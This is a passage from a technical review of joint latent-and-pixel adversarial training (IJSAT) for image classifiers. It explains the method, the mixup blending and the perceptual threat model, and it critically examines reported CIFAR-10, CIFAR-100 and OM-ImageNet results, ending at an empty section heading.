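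| Direction in which the loss rises | g | Rise from the latent change | Rise from the pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| along the curve | (1, 2) | 0.1004 | 0.0941 |
| across the curve | (−2, 1) | 0.0002 | 0.0941 |

The latent change and the pixel change both contribute to the attack when the classifier is weak along the curve, but the pixel change causes nearly all of the effect when the weakness lies across it.

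A joint example is an on-manifold perturbation with ordinary pixel noise δ added after decoding, so only the latent part stays near the manifold. In the table's second row, the joint attack moves the point to about (0.969, 1.032), which is 0.093 above the curve. Encoding this point gives a second code entry of 9.33, up from 0, so the final image's distance from the original in latent space is about 470 times the latent budget.

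The effect of the latent budget also depends on the flow. If G is the identity map and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the latent change is a pixel change of up to about 5/255. Any pixel change of up to about 13/255 can then be split into an allowed λ and an allowed δ, so joint training would be ordinary adversarial training with that budget instead of 8/255. A comparison between joint training and pixel training at 8/255 therefore has to rule out a larger budget as the cause of any difference.

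### The joint space attack

To search for λ and δ, Lau and colleagues use the joint space attack (JSA), which follows the gradient for both at once. They print the updates as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\eta_{\text{iter}}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\lambda_k}\mathcal{L}),\qquad \delta_{k+1}=\varepsilon_{\text{iter}}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_k}\mathcal{L})$$

where η_iter and ε_iter are the step sizes. Read literally, every step throws away the previous change and replaces it with a new one the size of a single step. On CIFAR-10 the step sizes are 0.005 and 2/255, a quarter of each budget, so the attack could never use more than a quarter of what it is allowed.

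Ordinary PGD also adds each step to the change so far and clips the result to the budget:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\eta,\eta]}\big(\lambda_k+\eta_{\text{iter}}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\lambda_k}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

$$\delta_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_k+\varepsilon_{\text{iter}}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_k}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

The difference is easy to see in a single code entry that starts at zero, with made-up gradient signs:

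| Step | Sign of the gradient | Printed update | With accumulation and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | + | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | + | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | + | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | + | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 6 | − | −0.005 | 0.015 |

The corrected form is an interpretation of the method, and Lau and colleagues do not print it. They very likely used it, because they describe the attack as similar to PGD and set budgets that the printed version could not reach. Yüksel and colleagues also write their L∞ latent search with both operations. The latent budget of 0.002 that appears once in the discussion of the experiments is probably another misprint. A single step of 0.005 would exceed it, so 0.02 is more plausible.

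One backward pass produces both gradients. Backpropagating through the classifier gives g, the gradient for δ, and continuing through the decoder gives Jᵀg, the gradient for λ. The attack computes both at the current image and then updates δ and λ together. If the decoder were the identity map, the two gradients would be the same, and the attack would take two pixel steps in the same direction.

### The neural perceptual threat model

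Lau and colleagues justify the latent part of their threat model by connecting it to work on human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to train a classifier against every change that a person cannot see. This would cover small pixel noise, slight warping and slight recolouring with one threat model. Nobody can compute the true perceptual distance between two images, so they replaced it with a distance measured inside a neural network:

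$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Here φ(x) is a long list of the network's internal activations for the image x, and ϵ is the perceptual budget. The set of images within this budget is the neural perceptual threat model.

Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS as the distance. The network turns an image into several layers of activations, each a grid of positions with many channels. At every position, LPIPS rescales the channel values so that their squares add up to one. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one list. The definition also allows other networks and neural distances.

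They then checked the LPIPS distance against human judgement. Participants saw a photograph and an altered version of it in random order, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. For each attack and strength, they compared the share of "different" answers with the average distance. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Even an untrained network matched people's answers better than the L2 distance did.

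The difficulty is in attacking within this budget. An L∞ budget is a box, so pixel PGD can return to it by clipping each value. The images within an LPIPS budget form a region with no simple shape. For each step, Laidlaw and colleagues' version of PGD approximates φ by a linear function with Jacobian J_φ and looks for the pixel change that raises the loss most for a given perceptual distance α. The solution is

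$$\delta^{*}=\alpha\,\frac{(J_\phi^{\top}J_\phi)^{-1}g}{\|(J_\phi^{+})^{\top}g\|_2}$$

where J_φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. These matrices are far too large to invert, so the attack solves the equation approximately in five iterations, which take six extra forward and backward passes through the network. If the new image is outside the budget, a further approximate search brings it back.

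### What Lemma 1 establishes

In Lemma 1, which covers only the case δ = 0, Lau and colleagues fit latent attacks into this threat model by using the flow's encoder G⁻¹ as φ. The match is exact only if the norm is allowed to vary, because Laidlaw and colleagues define their distance with the L2 norm, while joint training bounds the latent perturbation in the L∞ norm.

This choice of φ makes the attack simpler. Since J_φ is the inverse of the decoder's Jacobian J, the complicated pixel step becomes

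$$\delta^{*}=\alpha\,\frac{JJ^{\top}g}{\|J^{\top}g\|_2}$$

To first order, multiplying by J⁻¹ converts this pixel change into a change of code:

$$\alpha\,\frac{J^{\top}g}{\|J^{\top}g\|_2}$$

This is the L2 latent step that Yüksel and colleagues use. Ordinary backpropagation computes Jᵀg, so the attack has no matrix to invert.

Projecting a perturbation back into the budget also becomes exact. Every latent code corresponds to an image, so the attack can clip the code and decode it. An LPIPS attack cannot clip and decode activations this way, because most sets of activations do not correspond to any image. Lau and colleagues describe this advantage as needing no additional relaxation, which is true of the distance and the projection. The search for the worst perturbation is still approximate because, like pixel PGD, it follows local gradients of a complicated loss.

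Exact projection may matter little for adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues train with a faster attack that has no projection and only penalizes images that exceed the budget, so some of its examples end up outside the budget. They consider this unacceptable for testing a classifier but fine for training one, and their classifiers still became robust to several unseen attacks.

The lemma holds for any invertible G, so it does not show that latent distance follows human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues relied on a study with people to support their distance measure, but Lau and colleagues report no such study. They instead show attacked images and observe that the meaning has not changed.

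Latent distance probably measures how unusual a change is more than how visible it is, so we can also expect it to disagree with LPIPS. People can barely see faint pixel noise, but a well-trained flow should assign it a large latent distance. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks were also vulnerable to their perceptual attack. If latent distance behaved like LPIPS, a modest latent budget would already cover small pixel attacks, and the joint model would not need δ.

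Laidlaw and colleagues published their image pairs together with people's answers. Researchers could encode both images of each pair with a flow trained on similar photographs to test how well latent distance predicts what people notice.

The lemma also excludes the full joint attack. Lau and colleagues write that joint examples lie within the neural perceptual threat model, but when δ is nonzero, the final image can be far outside the latent budget, as the parabola example shows. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, they no longer call the joint model a special case of the perceptual one.

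### Blending images before the attack

The other half of the method comes from mixup. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, replaced single training images with weighted averages of two:

$$\bar{x}=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad \bar{y}=m\,y_i+(1-m)\,y_j$$

Each label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A blend of 70% frog and 30% truck therefore has the label 0.7 frog and 0.3 truck. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training on this label is the same as weighting two ordinary losses:

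$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}(\bar{x})=m\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\bar{x}),y_i)+(1-m)\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\bar{x}),y_j)$$

Training on the blends encourages the classifier's predictions to change gradually between training images. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup reduced the CIFAR-10 error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Mixup also made memorization harder. When they replaced half of the training labels with random ones, the error at the end of training was 44.6% without mixup and 12.7% with strong mixup. Blending only images of the same class did not bring the same gains.

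*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) combined mixup with adversarial training to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. The method computes one loss on blended pairs of unaltered images and another on blended pairs of attacked images, with each image attacked before blending. The classifier trains on the average of the two losses. On CIFAR-10, the clean error was 4.43% with ordinary training, 12.32% with adversarial training and 6.45% with the interpolated method.

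Lamb and colleagues offer two explanations. Robust classifiers seem to need more data, and blending creates new training examples. Adversarial training also appears to make the network's features retain more detail than the task requires. To measure this, they froze the features and trained a small network on top of them to predict random labels for 10,000 images. It got 92% of the labels right with features from ordinary training, 97% with features from adversarial training, and 71% with features from a version of their own method that blends hidden layers instead of pixels.

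Lau and colleagues object to attacking each photograph before blending, because the weighted average of two harmful changes is not necessarily harmful to the blend. Suppose that both attacks use the full pixel budget of 8 levels and that m = 0.7. The blended change is still 8 levels where the attacks push a pixel in the same direction, but only 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 levels where they push it in opposite directions. Lau and colleagues instead propose Robust Mixup, which blends the photographs first and then attacks the blend, using the blended loss.

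Attacking last makes a stronger training example. The attack finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, however, so Lau and colleagues go too far when they say that this order ensures the example maximizes it. A stronger example is also not necessarily better for clean accuracy, which Lamb and colleagues set out to improve. Lamb and colleagues' method keeps unaltered blends in every batch, while Robust Mixup trains only on attacked ones, so comparing the two complete methods does not isolate the effect of the order.

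The order can make much difference only when both photographs contribute substantially to the blend. Zhang and colleagues draw m from a Beta(τ, τ) distribution, where τ controls how strongly images mix. In their CIFAR-10 experiments τ is 1, so every value of m between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Lau and colleagues set τ to 0.1. They print the distribution as Beta(−τ, τ), but beta parameters cannot be negative, so they presumably used Beta(0.1, 0.1).

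With that distribution, one photograph makes up more than 90% of the blend in about 81% of draws, and more than 99% in about 64%. At m = 0.99, two opposing pixel changes of 8 levels have a weighted average of 7.84, so blending after the attack preserves almost all of the perturbation. Robust Mixup can therefore change the training examples substantially in only about a fifth of draws.

### The complete training procedure

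Interpolated joint space adversarial training (IJSAT) applies the joint attack to blended images. Lau and colleagues train the flow beforehand, and it stays fixed while the classifier learns. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the procedure works as follows:

1. Initialize the classifier's parameters θ.
2. Repeat the steps below over the training set for 120 epochs, in batches of 128.
3. Draw two labelled images, (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j).
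4. Draw the mixing weight m from the beta distribution.
5. Blend the images: x̄ = m x_i + (1 − m) x_j.
6. Blend the labels in the same proportion.
7. Encode the blend: z̄ = G⁻¹(x̄).
8. Run ten steps of the joint attack from z̄, using the blended loss, to find λ and δ. The training example is x̂ = G(z̄ + λ) + δ, clipped to valid pixel values.
9. Compute the blended loss of the classifier on x̂.
10. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to θ.
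11. Update θ with one ordinary training step.

Step 7 encodes the blended image instead of blending two codes, and the two operations give different results. In the parabola example, the images (−1, 1) and (1, 1) both lie on the curve and have the codes (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The midpoint of their codes is (0, 0), which decodes to the image (0, 0), also on the curve. The midpoint of their pixels is (0, 1), far above the curve. Its code is (0, 100), which the model would practically never produce at random.

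A blend of two photographs is likewise an unnatural image, such as a double exposure of a frog and a truck. A flow can encode it, since it can encode any array of pixels, but the latent attack then starts and stays off the manifold. Adding 0.02 to both entries of the code (0, 100) gives the point (0.02, 1.0006), which is as far above the curve as before. The attack moves the blend parallel to the curve, so the result is not on-manifold in the usual sense. The small value of τ limits this effect by keeping most blends close to ordinary photographs.

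Numerical errors could also be larger for blends. *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty* (2023) uses a flow's reconstruction error to recognize unfamiliar images, on the grounds that a flow can stretch distances enormously at points off the data manifold. Behrmann and colleagues found reconstruction failures on scenes and textures but not on house numbers, so unfamiliar images do not always cause them. Lau and colleagues report no reconstruction errors for blended images.

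Blending the latent codes of two images would avoid starting from an overlay of their pixels. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* proposes this kind of mixup, using the latent space of a generative model. However, the image decoded from a point between a frog's code and a truck's code may look like neither, or entirely like one of them, and the blended label would then be wrong.

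Lau and colleagues are not fully consistent about which version they use. Their algorithm blends pixels, but their description of Robust Mixup also mentions blended latent vectors. One possible reason is that the images in OM-ImageNet have StyleGAN codes, but a pixel blend of them generally doesn't.

### Cost in training and use

Each step of the joint attack has to decode the current latent code, run the classifier, and backpropagate through both networks, so it takes more computation than pixel PGD, which needs only the classifier. The CIFAR-10 classifier trains on 50,000 images for 120 epochs with ten attack steps per image, which requires 60 million backward passes through a Glow model of 32 flow steps. Encoding adds comparatively little, at one pass per blend, but the blends are new each time, so they can't be encoded in advance. The flow also has to be trained beforehand. The 2021 paper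 gives no training times.

Laidlaw and colleagues train with a fast perceptual attack that needs no generative model. If the classifier also measures the perceptual distance, ten steps of this attack take 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the classifier, compared with ten of each for pixel PGD. The flow removes the approximations in measuring distance and bringing the perturbation back within the budget, but whether it takes less compute depends on the flow's size relative to the classifier.

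At test time, the classifier receives the image directly, without the flow, as in Lin and colleagues' method, so a prediction takes no longer than with an ordinary network of the same design. The defence is also easier to evaluate than one that first cleans each image with a generator, because an evaluator can use AutoAttack or any other pixel attack without computing gradients through a generator.

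Lau and colleagues note that a common drawback of on-manifold training is that it needs an additional generator. They suggest that building the classifier itself from invertible layers and using its internal features as the latent space might avoid this, because one network could then both classify images and produce the perturbed ones.

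## Reported accuracy and robustness of joint-space training

Lau and colleagues found that IJSAT was more robust than plain adversarial training against every attack they tried. But on CIFAR-10, it did no better overall than TRADES, an established method that needs no generative model. Their figures below come from the 2021 preprint, not the 2023 journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*.

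### Methods and attacks

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments used a ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of the joint attack, an image budget ε of 8/255 and a latent budget η of 0.02. Training ran for 120 epochs, with the learning rate cut at epochs 75, 90 and 100.

The IJSAT paper compares its method with plain adversarial training and four variants. Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) is Lamb and colleagues' method, which blends images after attacking them. DMAT is Lin and colleagues' GAN-based method. The other two, TRADES and MART, change the loss and use neither blending nor a generative model.

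TRADES adds a penalty for differing outputs on the original and attacked images to the ordinary loss on the original:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Lau and colleagues set β to 6. MART has a similar penalty but gives more weight to training images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

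The three unseen attacks, elastic, JPEG and L2, come from Kang and colleagues. The elastic attack warps the image smoothly, so that neighbouring pixels move together. The JPEG attack converts small patches of the image into the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, runs PGD on those, and converts the result back into pixels. The L2 attack is PGD with an L2 budget.

### CIFAR-10

The figures are accuracies in per cent on the original test photographs. JSA-50 is the joint attack with 50 steps:

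| Test | Ordinary | Plain adversarial | DMAT | IAT | TRADES | MART | IJSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.69 | 84.15 | 82.77 | 86.45 | 82.86 | 82.81 | 83.16 |
| PGD-20 | 0.00 | 49.85 | 45.01 | 47.88 | 53.88 | 53.25 | 53.68 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 44.71 | 34.08 | 41.27 | 48.87 | 45.58 | 47.58 |
| JSA-50 | 0.00 | 45.71 | 36.78 | 40.17 | 48.27 | 46.73 | 47.43 |
| Elastic | 29.61 | 45.16 | 56.72 | 59.09 | 54.73 | 56.48 | 59.74 |
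| JPEG | 0.00 | 26.71 | 38.42 | 31.15 | 32.55 | 28.40 | 30.01 |
| L2 | 0.00 | 18.75 | 28.60 | 22.97 | 22.72 | 20.40 | 23.18 |
| Average | 17.76 | 45.01 | 46.05 | 47.00 | 49.13 | 47.67 | 49.25 |

IJSAT was 2.9 points more accurate than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack and 14.6 points more accurate under the elastic attack, but its clean accuracy was one point lower. It had the highest accuracy only under the elastic attack and on average. TRADES was slightly better under PGD and 1.3 points better under AutoAttack.

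Lau and colleagues conclude that IJSAT has the best average performance, but its lead over TRADES is only 0.12 points, and they report no repeated runs. They also give two different L2 results for TRADES, 22.72% in the main comparison and 23.72% in a later table. With the higher figure, TRADES would average 49.27% and overtake IJSAT.

The average is a poor measure of overall performance because accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and the joint attack all depends heavily on robustness to L∞ pixel changes, which is therefore counted three times. With only AutoAttack included from these three, the averages are 48.7% for IJSAT, 48.3% for TRADES, 48.2% for IAT and 48.1% for DMAT. The four methods have quite different strengths, and none is clearly best overall.

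DMAT was the most robust to JPEG and L2 attacks by a wide margin. Lau and colleagues found this surprising and attributed it to the GAN's inexact reconstructions. A classifier trained on images without fine detail may rely less on that detail, which would help against attacks that disturb it. But DMAT was by far the weakest of the adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack.

Under the elastic attack, IJSAT outperforms TRADES by a wide margin but IAT by only 0.65 points. Since IAT uses no flow, latent changes are not the only way to gain this kind of robustness. IJSAT's main advantage over IAT is under AutoAttack, where it scores 6.3 points higher, though its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. In this comparison, IAT improved clean accuracy by only 2.3 points over plain adversarial training, whereas Lamb and colleagues had reported almost six.

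The elastic attack was also weaker than the others. An ordinary classifier still labelled 29.61% of images correctly under it but none under JPEG or L2 attacks. Kang and colleagues warn against testing an attack at a single strength. One of their networks, trained against L2 changes, seemed robust to small elastic distortions, but larger ones showed that the robustness had not transferred. They therefore average the results for each attack over six strengths. Lau and colleagues report one result per attack and do not state the strengths, so their elastic results may not hold for stronger warping.

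The baseline may also be weak. Laidlaw and colleagues' L∞-trained classifier, which used a different training set-up, had 86.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack with the same pixel budget. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 4.3 points higher than that of Lau and colleagues' plain adversarial training, a larger difference than IJSAT made. The baseline's number of attack steps is also unclear. The main comparison labels it as five-step training, but the ablation table gives almost identical figures for ten-step training. If it used five, some of IJSAT's advantage could come from a longer attack search.

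### The joint attack as a test

Lau and colleagues call JSA a strong attack because it lowers accuracy about as much as AutoAttack does. A perfect search of the joint space would lower accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack, because the joint threat model includes every pixel change within 8/255.

In practice, JSA was less effective than AutoAttack against three of the six adversarially trained classifiers:

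| Training | AutoAttack | JSA-50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain adversarial | 44.71 | 45.71 | +1.00 |
| DMAT | 34.08 | 36.78 | +2.70 |
| IAT | 41.27 | 40.17 | −1.10 |
| TRADES | 48.87 | 48.27 | −0.60 |
| MART | 45.58 | 46.73 | +1.15 |
| IJSAT | 47.58 | 47.43 | −0.15 |

A positive difference means that JSA missed adversarial examples it could have reached. For DMAT, it missed them on at least 2.7% of the test images. JSA follows the gradient of a single loss, so it could fail for the same reasons that Croce and Hein found for plain PGD.

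Each classifier's robustness in the joint space is at most the lower of its two accuracies. Lau and colleagues might have obtained a tighter limit by counting an image as robust only when the classifier labeled it correctly under both attacks, since the two attacks may fool the classifier on different images. A better test would run AutoAttack's four searches over λ and δ together.

TRADES was 0.84 points more accurate than IJSAT under JSA, although it trained only on pixel changes and IJSAT trained on JSA examples. IJSAT's accuracy also dropped more from PGD-20 to JSA-50, by 6.3 points compared with 5.6 for TRADES and 4.1 for plain adversarial training. If joint training specifically protected against latent changes, IJSAT would probably have the smallest drop. But JSA ran for 50 steps and PGD for 20, so the longer search probably explains some of each drop. Running PGD for 50 steps on the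 same classifiers would show how much the latent changes contribute.

### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. IJSAT compares better with the other methods here:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 75.73 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 9.41 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
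| plain adversarial | 57.72 | 25.62 | 22.08 | 28.37 | 15.37 | 10.45 |
| DMAT | 59.99 | 22.49 | 19.34 | 28.25 | 12.56 | 8.71 |
| IAT | 61.86 | 23.55 | 19.69 | 31.90 | 13.60 | 9.93 |
| TRADES | 56.46 | 28.45 | 23.30 | 26.46 | 16.92 | 13.01 |
| MART | 52.81 | 29.49 | 24.09 | 27.71 | 16.08 | 14.16 |
| IJSAT | 55.83 | 29.84 | 23.97 | 33.47 | 17.28 | 14.95 |

IJSAT was the most robust method against PGD and all three unseen attacks, and MART beat it under AutoAttack by only 0.12 points. IJSAT averaged 29.2% over the six columns and TRADES, the next best, averaged 27.4%, a far larger gap than on CIFAR-10. Most of this gap comes from the elastic attack, where IJSAT was seven points better than TRADES. Under JPEG attacks it was only 0.36 points better.

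DMAT lost its advantage against JPEG and L2 attacks, doing worse than plain adversarial training on both even though it again used a GAN. This reversal, which Lau and colleagues do not discuss, makes inexact reconstruction a less convincing explanation for DMAT's success on CIFAR-10.

Joint training also did not recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, IJSAT was 1.9 points less accurate than plain adversarial training and almost 20 points less accurate than ordinary training.

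### OM-ImageNet

IJSAT's best results came on OM-ImageNet, Lin and colleagues' dataset of StyleGAN reconstructions. Lau and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 network, budgets and number of attack steps as Lin and colleagues, with 20 epochs of training. The latent attack in the table is a 50-step attack on the latent code alone:

| Test | Plain adversarial | DMAT | IAT | TRADES | MART | IJSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
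| Clean | 73.31 | 77.96 | 76.75 | 72.34 | 72.86 | 73.72 |
| PGD-50 | 38.88 | 37.86 | 37.58 | 47.76 | 45.43 | 50.85 |
| Latent attack | 7.23 | 20.53 | 9.41 | 10.04 | 8.61 | 23.92 |
| Fog | 19.76 | 31.78 | 27.07 | 26.86 | 25.34 | 32.70 |
| Snow | 46.39 | 51.19 | 48.36 | 51.13 | 51.00 | 57.23 |
| Elastic | 50.32 | 56.09 | 52.51 | 55.57 | 54.40 | 59.95 |
| Gabor | 50.43 | 51.61 | 51.02 | 55.79 | 54.27 | 59.82 |
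| JPEG | 10.23 | 14.31 | 13.33 | 10.28 | 8.95 | 22.47 |
| L2 | 41.98 | 51.36 | 43.24 | 46.75 | 44.63 | 56.40 |

IJSAT had the highest accuracy under every attack, including two other gradient attacks that the table omits. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of plain adversarial training but 4.2 points lower than DMAT's. DMAT alters the pixels and the latent code in separate copies of the images, so half of its training images contain no pixel noise. This may explain why it had higher clean accuracy but was much less robust to PGD.

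On OM-ImageNet, IJSAT improved accuracy under PGD by 12 points over plain adversarial training, compared with less than four on CIFAR-10. TRADES also gained more on OM-ImageNet, 8.9 points compared with 4.0, so part of the difference may come from an unusually weak baseline. Lau and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for OM-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 IJSAT's accuracy was six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. IJSAT's real advantage on OM-ImageNet could therefore be smaller than 12 points.

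Lau and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which generator produced IJSAT's training images. In the main text, they say every OM-ImageNet image already has a latent code, so no flow is needed to compute it. But they also say all models trained with their method use Glow, and in an appendix they describe training Glow on OM-ImageNet at its original resolution.

If the experiments used StyleGAN's latent codes, the results show that joint perturbations can work well with a GAN on images made to fit that GAN, but they are not evidence for flows. StyleGAN also has no encoder for blended images, so training would have had to blend the codes or search for a new code for each blended image.

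If IJSAT used Glow, its classifier was probably not trained on the latent attack in the table, because the figures for DMAT and plain adversarial training match those of Lin and colleagues, who attacked StyleGAN codes. IJSAT would then have withstood this attack better than DMAT, which trained on it. This would be good evidence that robustness learned in one generator's latent space carries over to another's. The same latent budget of 0.02 also allows different image changes in the two generators, since it limits 512-entry style codes in StyleGAN and codes as large as the image in Glow.

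The test images in the table are also reconstructions. Lin and colleagues tested DMAT on the original photographs too, contrary to Lau and colleagues' criticism that it was tested only on reconstructions. There is no comparable result for IJSAT on this dataset's original photographs.

### Clean accuracy and image corruptions

Lau and colleagues also report the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy on corrupted images among the methods they compared on CIFAR-10. These results come from two further classifiers with different pixel budgets:

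| Purpose of the classifier | Pixel budget | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 8/255 | 83.16% clean, 47.58% under AutoAttack |
| Clean accuracy | 0 | 96.9% clean |
| Corrupted images | 1/255 | 84.6% on corrupted images |

No single classifier achieved all three results. The robust classifier was 13.7 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained without pixel changes. Lau and colleagues removed the pixel changes because such changes lower clean accuracy, and they report no attack results for that classifier. For the classifier tested on corrupted images, they report neither clean accuracy nor robustness to attacks. In the abstract of the journal version, they nevertheless credit IJSAT with good standard accuracy, robustness and generalization together. This is fair only if users choose a separate setting for each goal.

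The clean accuracy of 96.9% is 0.3 points higher than that of Yüksel and colleagues' adversarial latent training. The other figures in the comparison match those in Yüksel and colleagues' paper, so Lau and colleagues probably copied them rather than retraining the models. The comparison omits Yüksel and colleagues' best result, 96.7%.

The two methods may have used latent changes of similar size. An L∞ budget of η = 0.02 on 3,072 code entries allows an L2 length of at most 1.11, close to Yüksel and colleagues' L2 budget of 1.0. However, the clean-accuracy version may not have kept η at 0.02, since Lau and colleagues say it followed Yüksel and colleagues' settings apart from the norm and the blending. Because the norm and the blending both differ, the comparison cannot show which one helped.

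For corrupted images, they used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with fifteen common kinds of damage such as noise and blur. A fixed procedure applies the damage, so no attacker searches for the worst case:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 74.3 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' fast perceptual attack | 82.4 |
| L∞ pixel changes | 82.7 |
| AdvProp | 82.9 |
| L2 pixel changes | 83.4 |
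| RLAT | 84.1 |
| IJSAT | 84.6 |

AdvProp normalizes attacked and unaltered images separately inside the network. RLAT trains on a relaxed version of attacks within an LPIPS budget. Each of these methods improved on ordinary training by at least eight points, and IJSAT beat RLAT by half a point, so most of the benefit is available without a flow. Lau and colleagues attribute IJSAT's result to combining perceptual and pixel changes, but they do not report a corruption test with either part removed.

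### Adding the joint attack to TRADES and MART

The joint attack can also supply training examples for methods with a different loss. Lau and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain adversarial | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 | 45.16 | 26.76 | 18.75 |
| plain adversarial + JSA | 82.75 | 53.15 | 47.47 | 59.67 | 28.79 | 22.69 |
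| TRADES | 82.86 | 53.88 | 48.87 | 54.73 | 32.55 | 23.72 |
| TRADES + JSA | 82.70 | 54.22 | 49.10 | 58.66 | 32.55 | 25.18 |
| MART | 82.81 | 53.25 | 45.58 | 56.48 | 28.40 | 20.47 |
| MART + JSA | 81.33 | 54.28 | 46.53 | 59.15 | 30.30 | 24.28 |

The original table also gives averages, but several do not match the values in their rows. For plain adversarial training, the printed average falls from 49.76 to 48.80 when JSA is added, but the table lists the change as a rise of 3.79.

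Joint-space training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.76 points for plain adversarial training, 0.95 for MART and 0.23 for TRADES. The joint attack added less to stronger methods, so the two kinds of improvement may overlap. The 0.23-point gain amounts to 23 test images and could easily be chance. Gains against elastic and L2 attacks were larger for all three methods, and they better support adding latent changes to TRADES or MART.

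Clean accuracy fell in all three cases, by 1.40 points for plain adversarial training, 0.16 for TRADES and 1.48 for MART. Lau and colleagues say in an appendix that adding JSA improves clean accuracy, as Lin and colleagues had found for latent changes, but JSA lowered it for the methods in the table.

Lau and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that contribute most to the predicted label, to suggest why JSA helps. In their picture of a leopard, the marked area covers more of the animal's face after training with JSA. They show only a few pictures, so the explanation remains a guess.

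TRADES with JSA was more robust than IJSAT on four of the five attacks in the table, including AutoAttack (49.10% against 47.58%). IJSAT was about one point better on the elastic attack and had 0.46 points more clean accuracy. These results favour combining the joint attack with TRADES over IJSAT for someone who has already trained a flow and mainly wants robustness to pixel changes.

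## Whether exact encoding explains the gains

Lau and colleagues credit much of joint training's success to the flow's exact codes. Their evidence comes from ablations, experiments that change one part of a method and retrain the classifier. All the ablations discussed here use CIFAR-10.

The ablations give fairly good evidence that poor reconstructions damage training and that exact encoding prevents this damage. But exact encoding can't explain why joint training beats ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the original photograph's pixels directly and so has no reconstruction error either. Any advantage over ordinary adversarial training has to come from the latent change itself, through its direction, size or both.

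### The joint attack with a GAN and with a flow

Lau and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, ran the joint attack through it instead of the flow, and trained a classifier on the results. Neither version blended images. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Pixel changes only | Joint, GAN | Joint, flow | Flow minus GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.15 | 76.43 | 82.75 | +6.32 |
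| PGD-20 | 49.85 | 47.04 | 53.15 | +6.11 |
| AutoAttack | 44.71 | 43.10 | 47.47 | +4.37 |
| JSA-50 | 45.71 | 43.82 | 47.10 | +3.28 |
| Elastic | 45.16 | 39.35 | 59.67 | +20.32 |
| JPEG | 26.76 | 18.63 | 28.79 | +10.16 |
| L2 | 18.75 | 26.09 | 22.69 | −3.40 |

The flow did better on six of the seven tests. Lau and colleagues report gains in their text of about 10% for clean accuracy and 14% for L∞ attacks, but their table shows only about six points for each. They also report a gain of about 9% against unseen attacks, which matches the average of the table's last three rows, but that average includes a loss under L2.

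Joint training with the GAN was worse than training with no latent change, except under the L2 attack. Reconstruction error is a plausible cause. The GAN version of the attack starts from G(z), an imperfect copy of the photograph, so the classifier never trains on the photograph itself. Its clean accuracy was 7.7 points lower than with pixel training. Lau and colleagues also suggest that a classifier trained on reconstructions generalizes poorly to real photographs.

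Lau and colleagues say that the generator is the only difference between their two joint classifiers. But changing the generator also changes the image quality, the code length and how much the same latent budget changes the pixels. They report no measure of image quality or reconstruction error for either model, and they don't give the GAN's code length. If it were 128 entries, a common length for GANs on CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 0.02 would allow an L2 change of up to 0.23 in the code, compared with 1.11 for the flow's 3,072 entries. Each entry of a shorter code may change the pixels more, which could offset the smaller L2 change. If it doesn't, the GAN classifier may have received something close to ordinary adversarial training on flawed copies of the images.

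### DMAT with a GAN and with a flow

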